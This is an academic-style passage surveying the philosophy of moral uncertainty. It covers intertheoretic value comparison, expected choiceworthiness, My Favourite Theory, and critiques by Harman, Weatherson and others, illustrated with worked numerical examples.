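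The conflict depends on how units on the two theories compare. Suppose one unit on T2 is worth k units on T1. The lottery beats C after heads only if 1 > 0.3 + 0.6k, and after tails only if k > 0.3 + 0.6k. Both conditions hold only when k is between 0.75 and about 1.17. An exchange rate outside this range would remove the conflict for Bob, but other charities with other scores would produce the same conflict at the new rate.

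Still, the example does not show that comparisons in particular are the problem. The usual form of maximizing expected choiceworthiness already rejects state dominance, since it scores C at 0.45 and the lottery at 0.375. Suppose Bob gives to C, then sees how the coin landed and may redirect the money to the charity that the lottery would have chosen. He will redirect it however the coin landed. The awkward result is that he ends up with exactly what the lottery would have given him, although both theories rank that plan below sticking with C.

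The case also raises a doubt about the acceptability rule, which relies on agreement among theories more than any averaging rule does. If Bob may take the lottery against the verdict of both theories, it is unclear why a unanimous verdict that an act is gravely wrong should determine whether he may do it. But the acceptability rule avoids this problem here because it does not average. Suppose any score below 0.3 on T1 or below 0.6 on T2 is a grave wrong. The rule then excludes the lottery before the toss. After the toss, it excludes A, which scores 0 on T2, and B, which scores 0 on T1. Someone who used only this rule would choose C at every stage.

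### Averaging over final outcomes

A hedger who wants to keep state dominance could average over final outcomes instead of options. Dietrich and Jabarian show that "maximize expected value" is ambiguous in this way and distinguish four main versions.

- Standard: each theory evaluates the whole option, including its factual risks, and one averages the results.
- Ex-Post: one averages the value of every possible final outcome on every theory.
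- Ex-Ante: one works out the chance of ending up with each amount of moral value, given doubt about both facts and morality. Each theory then evaluates that spread of chances, and one averages the results.
- Reverse: the same as Ex-Ante, but done separately for each factual outcome before averaging.

Their example has two risk-averse theories with equal credence. The morally risky option leads to an outcome worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The factually risky option leads, with equal chances, to an outcome worth 4 on both theories or an outcome worth 0 on both. Each theory values this factual gamble at 1, which is 1 less than its average of 2. The Standard version scores the morally risky option at 2 and the factually risky one at 1, so it keeps the theories' risk aversion about facts but is risk-neutral about morality. Ex-Post scores both options at 2, and Ex-Ante scores both at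 1. Reverse scores the morally risky option at 1 and the factually risky one at 2.

Dietrich and Jabarian do not discuss Bob, but their four versions apply to him. The last two versions require T1 to assign values to more kinds of gamble than the example specifies. The figures below assume that T1 values a gamble by averaging the square roots of its possible values and squaring the result, which agrees with p² for gambles between A and B.

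| Version | Lottery | C | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.375 | 0.45 | C |
| Ex-Post | 0.5 | 0.45 | Lottery |
| Ex-Ante | 0.375 | 0.444 | C |
| Reverse | 0.375 | 0.444 | C |

So a hedger can choose the lottery by using the Ex-Post version, which still counts as hedging because both credences and stakes affect the result. But Ex-Post has a serious defect, which Reverse shares. If Bob became certain of T1, Ex-Post would still favour the lottery, by 0.5 to 0.3, even though T1 ranks C first. The rule would then be overruling T1 about risk, with no moral doubt left to address.

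Ex-Ante avoids it, and does better than the Standard version in Bob's case. It favours C before the toss and still does afterwards, because it penalizes A and B for being worth either 1 or 0 depending on which theory is true. But this doesn't generalize. If C's scores fall to 0.251 on T1 and 0.501 on T2, both theories still rank it just above the lottery, but Ex-Ante scores C at 0.371 and the lottery at 0.375, which violates moral dominance.

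Dietrich and Jabarian also prove that all versions agree if and only if one is certain that the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes. They doubt that many people, if any, are certain of this. A hedger with even a little credence in a theory like T1 must therefore choose between versions, and Dietrich and Jabarian offer no argument for one over the others.

### Why comparisons might be meaningless

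Doubts about intertheoretic comparison also arise without cases like Bob's. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney describes someone who gives equal credence to utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, and who could kill one person to save several. A hedger needs some number of lives at which killing becomes the better choice. It is hard to imagine what would make seven the correct number instead of six or twelve. According to Tarsney, Nissan-Rozen is among the critics who doubt that anything could explain such a number.

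Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates two problems. First, some theories have such different conceptions of what makes an act choiceworthy that they may have no common quantity to compare. Second, even theories that share a conception don't fix the size of their units, which is why Harry could make animals equal to humans in two ways that carried very different weight.

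Attempts to set a common unit of value across moral theories have run into trouble. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. The exchange rate between theories then changes with the available options, and Tarsney notes that this can require a person to knowingly follow a course of action that is worse on every theory than some alternative. Andrew Sepielli proposed finding a set of options on which two theories agree about the ratios between value differences, and treating each difference as the same size on both theories. But two theories can share several such sets that imply different exchange rates, and Sepielli gave up the proposal. Jacob Ross suggested inferring the comparisons from judgements about which choices would be rational under moral doubt, but this leaves the comparisons themselves unexplained.

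In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) instead uses axioms to defend maximizing expected value. If a person's overall judgements under moral doubt satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and a form of moral dominance, one can represent them as maximizing an expected value, and the representation supplies the exchange rates between theories. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that many sets of judgements satisfy the same conditions but have different exchange rates and verdicts. The axioms give no reason to prefer one set, so the choice is still arbitrary.

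### Theories that share a measure

Tarsney's answer to the sceptics is deliberately modest. He looks for groups of theories with enough common content to supply a unit, and calls them comparability classes. His main example is Clara, who is certain that only consequences matter and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is also good in itself. She has a credence of p in a theory on which only pleasure counts, and 1 − p in a theory on which both count. A hedon is a unit of pleasure. An aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. Clara can then score any option O as follows:

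EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

If p is 0.7, a concert that yields 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons scores 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16, and beats a massage that yields 14 hedons. The theory that values both goods already contains an exchange rate between them, so nobody has to invent one. The method extends to any number of theories that agree about pleasure. It can even compare a theory on which only pleasure matters with one on which only knowledge matters, provided Clara also gives some credence to a theory on which both matter.

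The method assumes that a hedon has the same value on each theory, which may be false. Clara might accept the pleasure-only theory because she thinks pleasure has value independently of anyone's attitudes, but accept the broader theory only if she supposes that value depends on what people care about. Pleasure would then be good on both theories, but perhaps not equally good.

Tarsney thinks the most useful thing for theories to share is a procedure for dealing with factual doubt. David, for example, believes in absolute moral requirements and treats each one as binding when he thinks its conditions are more likely than not to hold. He can apply the same threshold to moral doubt, without averaging anything.

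This gives a hedger a principled reply to Nissan-Rozen. T1 and T2 disagree about how to handle factual risk, so they lack the common content that Tarsney considers most important, and Bob may have no good way to average them. Clara's theories, as Tarsney sets them up, differ only about what is valuable. He argues that if comparison works in some cases, its failure in others is no reason to give up hedging where it works. That seems right, but it limits hedging to far fewer cases, because many of those that made it attractive, such as conflicts between utilitarianism and absolute rights, involve theories with little in common.

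### Doing without comparisons

If comparisons between moral theories are meaningless, the natural fallback is a rule that doesn't use them. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. A bold option scores 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, and a safe option scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory selects the bold option, and critics object that it ignores the larger loss on T2. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that this objection begs the question, because three units on T2 outweigh one unit on T1 only given an exchange rate between them, and neither theory includes one.

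Gustafsson also replies to the complaint that My Favourite Theory may require someone to follow utilitarianism even when 98 variants of a rival theory all oppose it. Critics who say that the variants should count together need a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory could use the same grouping. If the critics mean instead that one should do whatever is most likely to be right, their own rule can lead to cyclical choices.

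Yet in the same 2022 paper Gustafsson turned against the theory he had defended. He imagines someone with equal credence in T1 and T2 who is about to read a new argument that will support one of them. Whichever it supports will rise to, say, 0.6. The person will then choose between these options:

| Option | If the argument supports T1 | If the argument supports T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 |
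| Safe | 4 on both | 4 on both |

My Favourite Theory selects the bold option in both cases. But if T1 is true, the chance that the argument supports T1 is 0.6, so the expected value of always being bold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1. By symmetry it is also 3.4 on T2, while always playing safe is worth 4 on both. So a follower of My Favourite Theory is committed to a plan that is worse than playing safe on every theory they believe possible, and one can see this without comparing the theories.

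The stakes need not depend on which theory the evidence supports, a feature that may look contrived. In a longer version, Gustafsson has a separate chance event fix the stakes. With the same credences, the rule's plan is then worth 5.3 on each theory, while another plan is worth 6. Adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it does not help either, since that would mean ignoring the new moral argument.

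The result also covers other rules that avoid comparisons between theories, including choosing the option most likely to be right, scoring options by their rank on each theory, and normalizing each theory's range or variance over the available options. Without such comparisons, a choice between the bold and safe options is only a case where the theories disagree and one is slightly more credible, so it is hard to see how any of these rules could avoid favouring the bold option both times.

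Gustafsson still thinks that comparisons are arbitrary. Even a universal scale of moral value would not help, he argues, because utilitarianism could have versions with larger or smaller stakes, and no argument for utilitarianism supports one size over another. He concludes that maximizing expected value may be the best approach anyway, because any exchange rate between theories, used consistently, protects a person from plans with a lower expected value than some alternative on every theory. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, is more pessimistic. He argues that the expectation is undefined under very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every approach to moral doubt has pathological results.

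Bob's case shows a limit to Gustafsson's guarantee. Gustafsson measures plans by their expected value, as a risk-neutral theory does. When Bob redirects his money after the coin has landed, he follows a plan with an expected value of 0.5 on T1, compared with 0.3 for C. But the plan's value according to T1 is only 0.25. A consistent maximizer can therefore also follow a plan that is worse on all the theories by their own standards.

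### The agent's own desires

Makins proposes taking the numbers from a person's desires. On this proposal, the person should ask how much they would desire an option, supposing the theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. In answering, the person balances their moral commitments against their other interests, and the same person's desires measure the stakes under every theory.

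Makins gives the example of a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in a theory that favours family. Giving to a malaria charity scores 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the family theory, while giving to relatives scores 10 and 60. Weighted by credence, the charity wins by 424 to 40, almost entirely because the impartial theory uses large numbers. But the winner may not care that much more about the charity, supposing the impartial theory is true. On that supposition, the strength of their desires might be 30 for giving to the charity and 10 for giving to relatives. Supposing the family theory is true, it might be 10 and 60. Giving to relatives then wins by 40 to 18. Using desires also works for moral codes that assign no scores, such as the Ten Commandments, because a person can still have stronger and weaker desires about keeping them.

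The proposal also suggests an answer to Nissan-Rozen's dilemma. If Bob's desires obey expected utility theory, then supposing T1 is true, he desires C as much as a 54.8% chance of A. That figure reflects both C's worth and an aversion to gambling, which was a problem when it was meant to measure moral value but is not a problem when it measures desire. With this measure of desire, moral dominance and state dominance cannot conflict.

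A drawback of this proposal is that the stakes depend on how much the person cares about acting morally. Someone who would hardly mind committing a grave wrong has little reason to avoid the risk of doing so. Makins can accept this, because the proposal concerns what is rational given a person's ends. But it doesn't support the acceptability rule for people who are indifferent to morality, however grave the wrongs they risk.

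## Whether moral doubt should affect what one does

Nissan-Rozen doubts that anyone can weigh moral theories against each other. Other critics think that doubts about morality usually have no bearing on how a person should act, a view Harman (2015) calls Actualism in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*. If Actualism is true, people don't need to weigh the theories or compare the stakes across them.

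On this view, what a person should do depends on their beliefs about non-moral facts and on whichever moral theory is true. Harman gives the example of Barbara, a police officer who has promised to practise her shooting. She is 90% sure that the range is empty, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Barbara should not shoot, because she might kill someone, and her belief that killing a cleaner would be wrong gives her no further reason not to.

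Another of Harman's cases has the same odds, but the doubt is purely moral. A father has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he should keep the promise, but some conservative speeches have left him with a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. He has no doubts about how well women drive. Suppose that breaking the promise scores −10 on the first view, teaching Sue scores −1,000 on the second, and everything else scores 0. Refusing has an expected choiceworthiness of −9 and teaching her has −100, so a maximizer refuses. The acceptability rule also favors refusing if a credence of 0.1 is enough to make a theory serious and breaking the promise is not a grave wrong.

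Harman thinks the father should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused out of caution. This case is harder for hedging than the foie gras case, because here the cautious act wrongs somebody. Matheson's principle does not require the father to refuse, since the father thinks refusing is probably wrong.

Brian Weatherson takes a similar position in *Running Risks Morally* (2014). Drivers who run red lights act wrongly even if they hit nobody, because they endanger people. But according to Weatherson, a mere chance that eating meat is wrong should not change what anyone eats. Tarsney names Brian Hedden as another critic who denies that moral beliefs affect what rationality requires.

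### The argument from blame

Harman's main argument has five steps.

1. If a person's moral beliefs and credences settle what they should do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what it requires.
2. A person is to blame for an act only if, given everything they believed, they should not have done it.
3. So people who do wrong because they are certain of a false moral view are blameless.
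4. But some of these people are to blame.
5. So moral beliefs and credences do not settle what a person should do.

Step 2 fits cases of factual error. For example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. Given her beliefs, she does what she should, and she is not to blame.

For step 4, Harman describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Unlike Anne, who did not know that she was poisoning anyone, Max knows that he is killing innocent people. Harman holds that people deserve blame when they do wrong because they care too little about what actually matters morally, such as innocent lives. She rejects the view that Max is to blame only for having thought carelessly about morality, because it understates the seriousness of the killings and because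 Max may have thought about morality as much as most people do. Ethics is hard enough that even careful people sometimes reach terrible conclusions.

Tarsney doubts that we can judge Max fairly, because it is so hard to imagine him having good grounds for his belief. In a less distracting case from Samuel Kerstein, Colonel Mikavitch expects the enemy to capture her and torture her into revealing where several persecuted families are hiding. After careful thought, she concludes that Kant's moral law permits suicide in her situation, and she takes poison. If Kant's law is the true moral law, but she made a subtle mistake and it forbids her suicide, her sincere belief seems to make her less blameworthy.

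Tarsney says the argument needs the premise that false moral beliefs never excuse anyone, but it seems to need less than that. Step 3 says that all such people are blameless, so a single blameworthy Max would refute it. Tarsney's objection to step 2 is more promising. Rationality and blame may follow different rules, in which case Max could act rationally on his beliefs and still deserve blame through bad moral luck. On a utilitarian view, for instance, whether to blame someone depends on whether blaming them does any good.

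In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, Jay Geyer replies that the argument refutes only one version of the view it targets. A hedger could make a claim about rationality instead of morality, or say that only justified moral beliefs count.

Harman's paper answers each. It answers the claim about rationality with the example of Bill, who does not care about morality at all. The case for caution seems as strong for Bill as for anyone else, so it cannot be advice about how to pursue one's goals. But this reply does not affect the enkratic argument, which appeals to what a person believes they ought to do, not to their goals.

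Harman argues against the appeal to justified beliefs by saying that Max could have learned his morality from people he had reason to trust and would still be to blame. A hedger could deny that anyone can be justified in being certain of a view like Max's, a position Harman has also considered. The hedger could similarly say that the father's credence of 0.1 is far too high. This protects hedging from the worst cases, but it tells some people to act on beliefs they lack, which weakens hedging because part of its appeal was that people can only act on the beliefs they have.

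### The charge of fetishism

Weatherson's main objection concerns hedgers' motives. Two people might give up meat even though both think eating it is probably permissible. Asha does it because she hates to think of animals suffering. Leo doesn't care what happens to animals but wants to avoid the risk of doing wrong. Weatherson thinks hedgers have to be like Leo, who makes a fetish of morality. A good person saves a drowning child because the child needs help, and isn't motivated by the thought that rescuing children is right.

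In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks quotes Weatherson's example of Martha, who would rather have steak than tofu and is fairly sure that eating meat is permissible, which the example assumes is true. Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and she has no duty to. Weatherson concludes that only a concern for morality as such could lead her to order the tofu.

Weatherson adds a comparison with self-interest. A man's colleague believes that only love and the appreciation of beauty make a life go well, which the man thinks is probably false, though he is not certain. He could easily stop at an art gallery on his way home, but the art would leave him cold, so he doesn't bother. That seems reasonable. Tarsney suspects it seems so only because the colleague's theory is implausible. Someone might instead be unsure whether well-being consists in feeling good from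 moment to moment or in being satisfied with one's life as a whole. They could sensibly give up a little pleasure for an experience they will look back on with satisfaction.

Tarsney also denies that caring about morality as such is a vice. Someone who returns an overpaid tax refund "because it was the right thing to do" seems admirable. Weatherson has to say that such people are mistaken about their own motives. People can also act from this motive without consciously thinking about it, just as a pilot can run through the safety checks out of concern for the passengers without thinking about the passengers at every step.

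Besides, a hedger need not be like Leo. Andrew Sepielli points out that concern for a cow's suffering can move someone who is unsure whether that suffering matters morally. Asha is like this, but that may not make her a hedger, since she might feel the same concern whatever her moral credences were. Tarsney answers this problem with an idea from Jamie Dreier, that good people want to care, for its own sake, about whatever matters. If Leo had this desire, thinking that animal suffering might matter would lead him to develop some concern for animals, which would then keep him from eating them.

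Hicks grants the critics more. Their objection seems to rest on the view that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A hedger might fail this test by ignoring those reasons or by responding to the wrong ones. Hicks argues that a hedger can still pass, because obstacles to acting well create moral reasons of their own. For example, if a corrupt politician blocks fairer laws, voters have a reason to remove the politician or, if they cannot, to find another way to promote those laws.

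Moral doubt is also an obstacle, since it makes it hard to do the right thing except by luck. A person in doubt has a reason to settle it if possible, and otherwise to take the best remaining course, which is to hedge when there is a safe option. Someone who hedges on this basis is responding to a moral reason, and a person who ignores that reason may be the one who cares too little. When no option is safe, as may be true of some decisions about abortion, the reason may not favour hedging.

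A critic could object that hedging is best only for someone who aims to act permissibly, whatever that turns out to involve, and Weatherson finds that aim suspect. Hicks answers with two examples. Anthony wonders whether to set his cat on fire for fun and says that he just wants to do the right thing. Fatima says the same about whether to fail a student for plagiarism. Something is badly wrong with Anthony because he seems to have no idea what rightness could involve. Fatima has some idea, and her wish to do right is not disturbing. Hicks accepts that the existence of these second-best moral reasons needs a fuller defence. But the objection also has a problem, because refusing to hedge on the grounds that it would deprive one's act of moral worth shows at least as much preoccupation with one's own moral record as Leo's vegetarianism does.

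### Doubt about the rule itself

People can also be unsure how to handle moral doubt. Someone torn between maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the acceptability rule and My Favourite Theory seems to need a further rule for choosing among them, but they may doubt that rule too, and so on without end. Weatherson concludes that every theorist must eventually hold people to a standard they might sincerely reject, and that it may as well be a standard about what is truly valuable.

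Tarsney agrees that at least one principle must apply to people whatever they believe, but argues that it is the enkratic principle. Being rational just is responding coherently to one's reasons as one understands them, so doubting the principle does not release anyone from it. By contrast, a person can reject a moral principle such as "maximize happiness" without being incoherent. The regress therefore stops at the rule for handling moral doubt. However, this means that people must follow the enkratic principle even when they have good grounds for thinking it false, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people should act on their own beliefs.

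It is also unclear how much the principle requires. Under Wedgwood's version, people should maximize expected choiceworthiness, but Tarsney doubts that a somewhat risk-averse person is irrational. A weaker version rules out only stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach at least one level.

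The risotto dominates the foie gras, because it is certain to be harmless and the foie gras is not. But the weaker version does not require Susan, the doctor with two patients, to split the drug. Giving it all to Anne is certain to score 50. Splitting it has an even chance of scoring 98 but might score only 49. Giving it all to Charlotte is the only option that could score 100. No option dominates another, so Susan may choose any of the three.

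The weaker version handles Nissan-Rozen's case better. On his scores, charity C dominates the lottery. Once the coin has landed, neither C nor the charity selected by the coin dominates the other, so Bob may stick with C.

Tarsney also considers a combined version, which first merges theories that agree about risk, using the rule they share. If both of Susan's views handle factual risk by averaging, she should split the drug after all. Tarsney does not decide between these versions, so the reply to Weatherson is stronger than the case for any particular form of hedging.

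Real people face a further regress. They cannot calculate the expected choiceworthiness of everything they might do, so they need shortcuts, and they may be unsure which shortcuts to trust. Tarsney answers that deliberation itself has downsides, so people should stop deliberating about morality when thinking longer would probably do more harm than good. In the same way, a customer in an ice cream shop might start out favouring mint chocolate chip, switch to chocolate raspberry after half a minute's thought, and soon decide that further thought is not worth the wait.

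### What "should" means

The two sides may seem to be answering different questions. A hedger can accept that teaching Sue to drive is in fact the right act, but holds that refusing is the reasonable one given everything the father believes, including his moral doubts.

Harman rejects this truce, because Actualism also answers the question of what a person should do given their whole state of mind. Harman argues by analogy with belief. If Mary mistakes a bad method of reasoning for a good one and sees that it leads to a certain conclusion, she still should not believe the conclusion. Similarly, Harman allows that the father should refuse if he is to be guided by his moral credences, but finds this uninteresting because he should not be guided by them.

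Mary's case does show that endorsing a method does not make it a good one. But if Mary rejected the conclusion while still trusting the method, her thinking would have a different fault, the one Tarsney's account of rationality identifies. Harman also finds it plausible that a person who reasons well should become a little less confident when someone they respect tells them their reasoning is bad. Doubts about how to reason would then affect what one should believe. Harman replies that morality may work differently, but does not explain why it would.

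Critics and hedgers still disagree about whether this kind of coherence matters when it leads people to do wrong. The critics' strongest example is the father, whose coherence does not help Sue. Hedgers are most persuasive when they consider the person who has to decide. Tarsney asks how someone who accepts Actualism should choose when they do not know which theory is true. They could act on their best guess, but that is close to My Favourite Theory and makes moral beliefs relevant again. Otherwise they have no rational way to choose. Harman's account suggests that the father should notice that he would be treating his daughter worse than his son because she is female, but this helps only if he can see that it matters more than what the speaker told him.

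Hicks, in *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, questions whether a moral theory has to help people work out what they ought to do. A full and accurate account of how to hit a baseball would be useless to a beginner, who does better with "keep your eye on the ball". In the same way, a moral theory can be right about what people ought to do without telling them how to work it out.

Hicks proposes a position between the two sides, that people ought to do the best thing they can do in response to reasons, given what they are like at the time. In one example, Ayo, a conscientious doctor, has enough of a drug to cure either two patients or one disabled patient who needs a larger dose. Ayo does not know which choice is right and is strongly averse to moral risk, but can ask the hospital's ethicist. Even if one of the two treatment options is in fact best, Ayo could not choose it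 without a sudden and unreasoned change of character, so Ayo ought to ask the ethicist.

This avoids an unwelcome result for hedgers. If someone's credence were split between a duty to torture puppies and a duty to torture kittens, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would tell them to torture something. Hicks says they ought to do anything better that they can, even if only taking a nap. But on this view moral doubt matters most for people who already care about doing right. Suppose that animals do not matter and that a dinner of veal and foie gras would please one's guests most. A cook who worried about wronging animals might be unable to serve it, and so would have no duty to, while a cook with the same doubts who cared less about morality ought to serve it.
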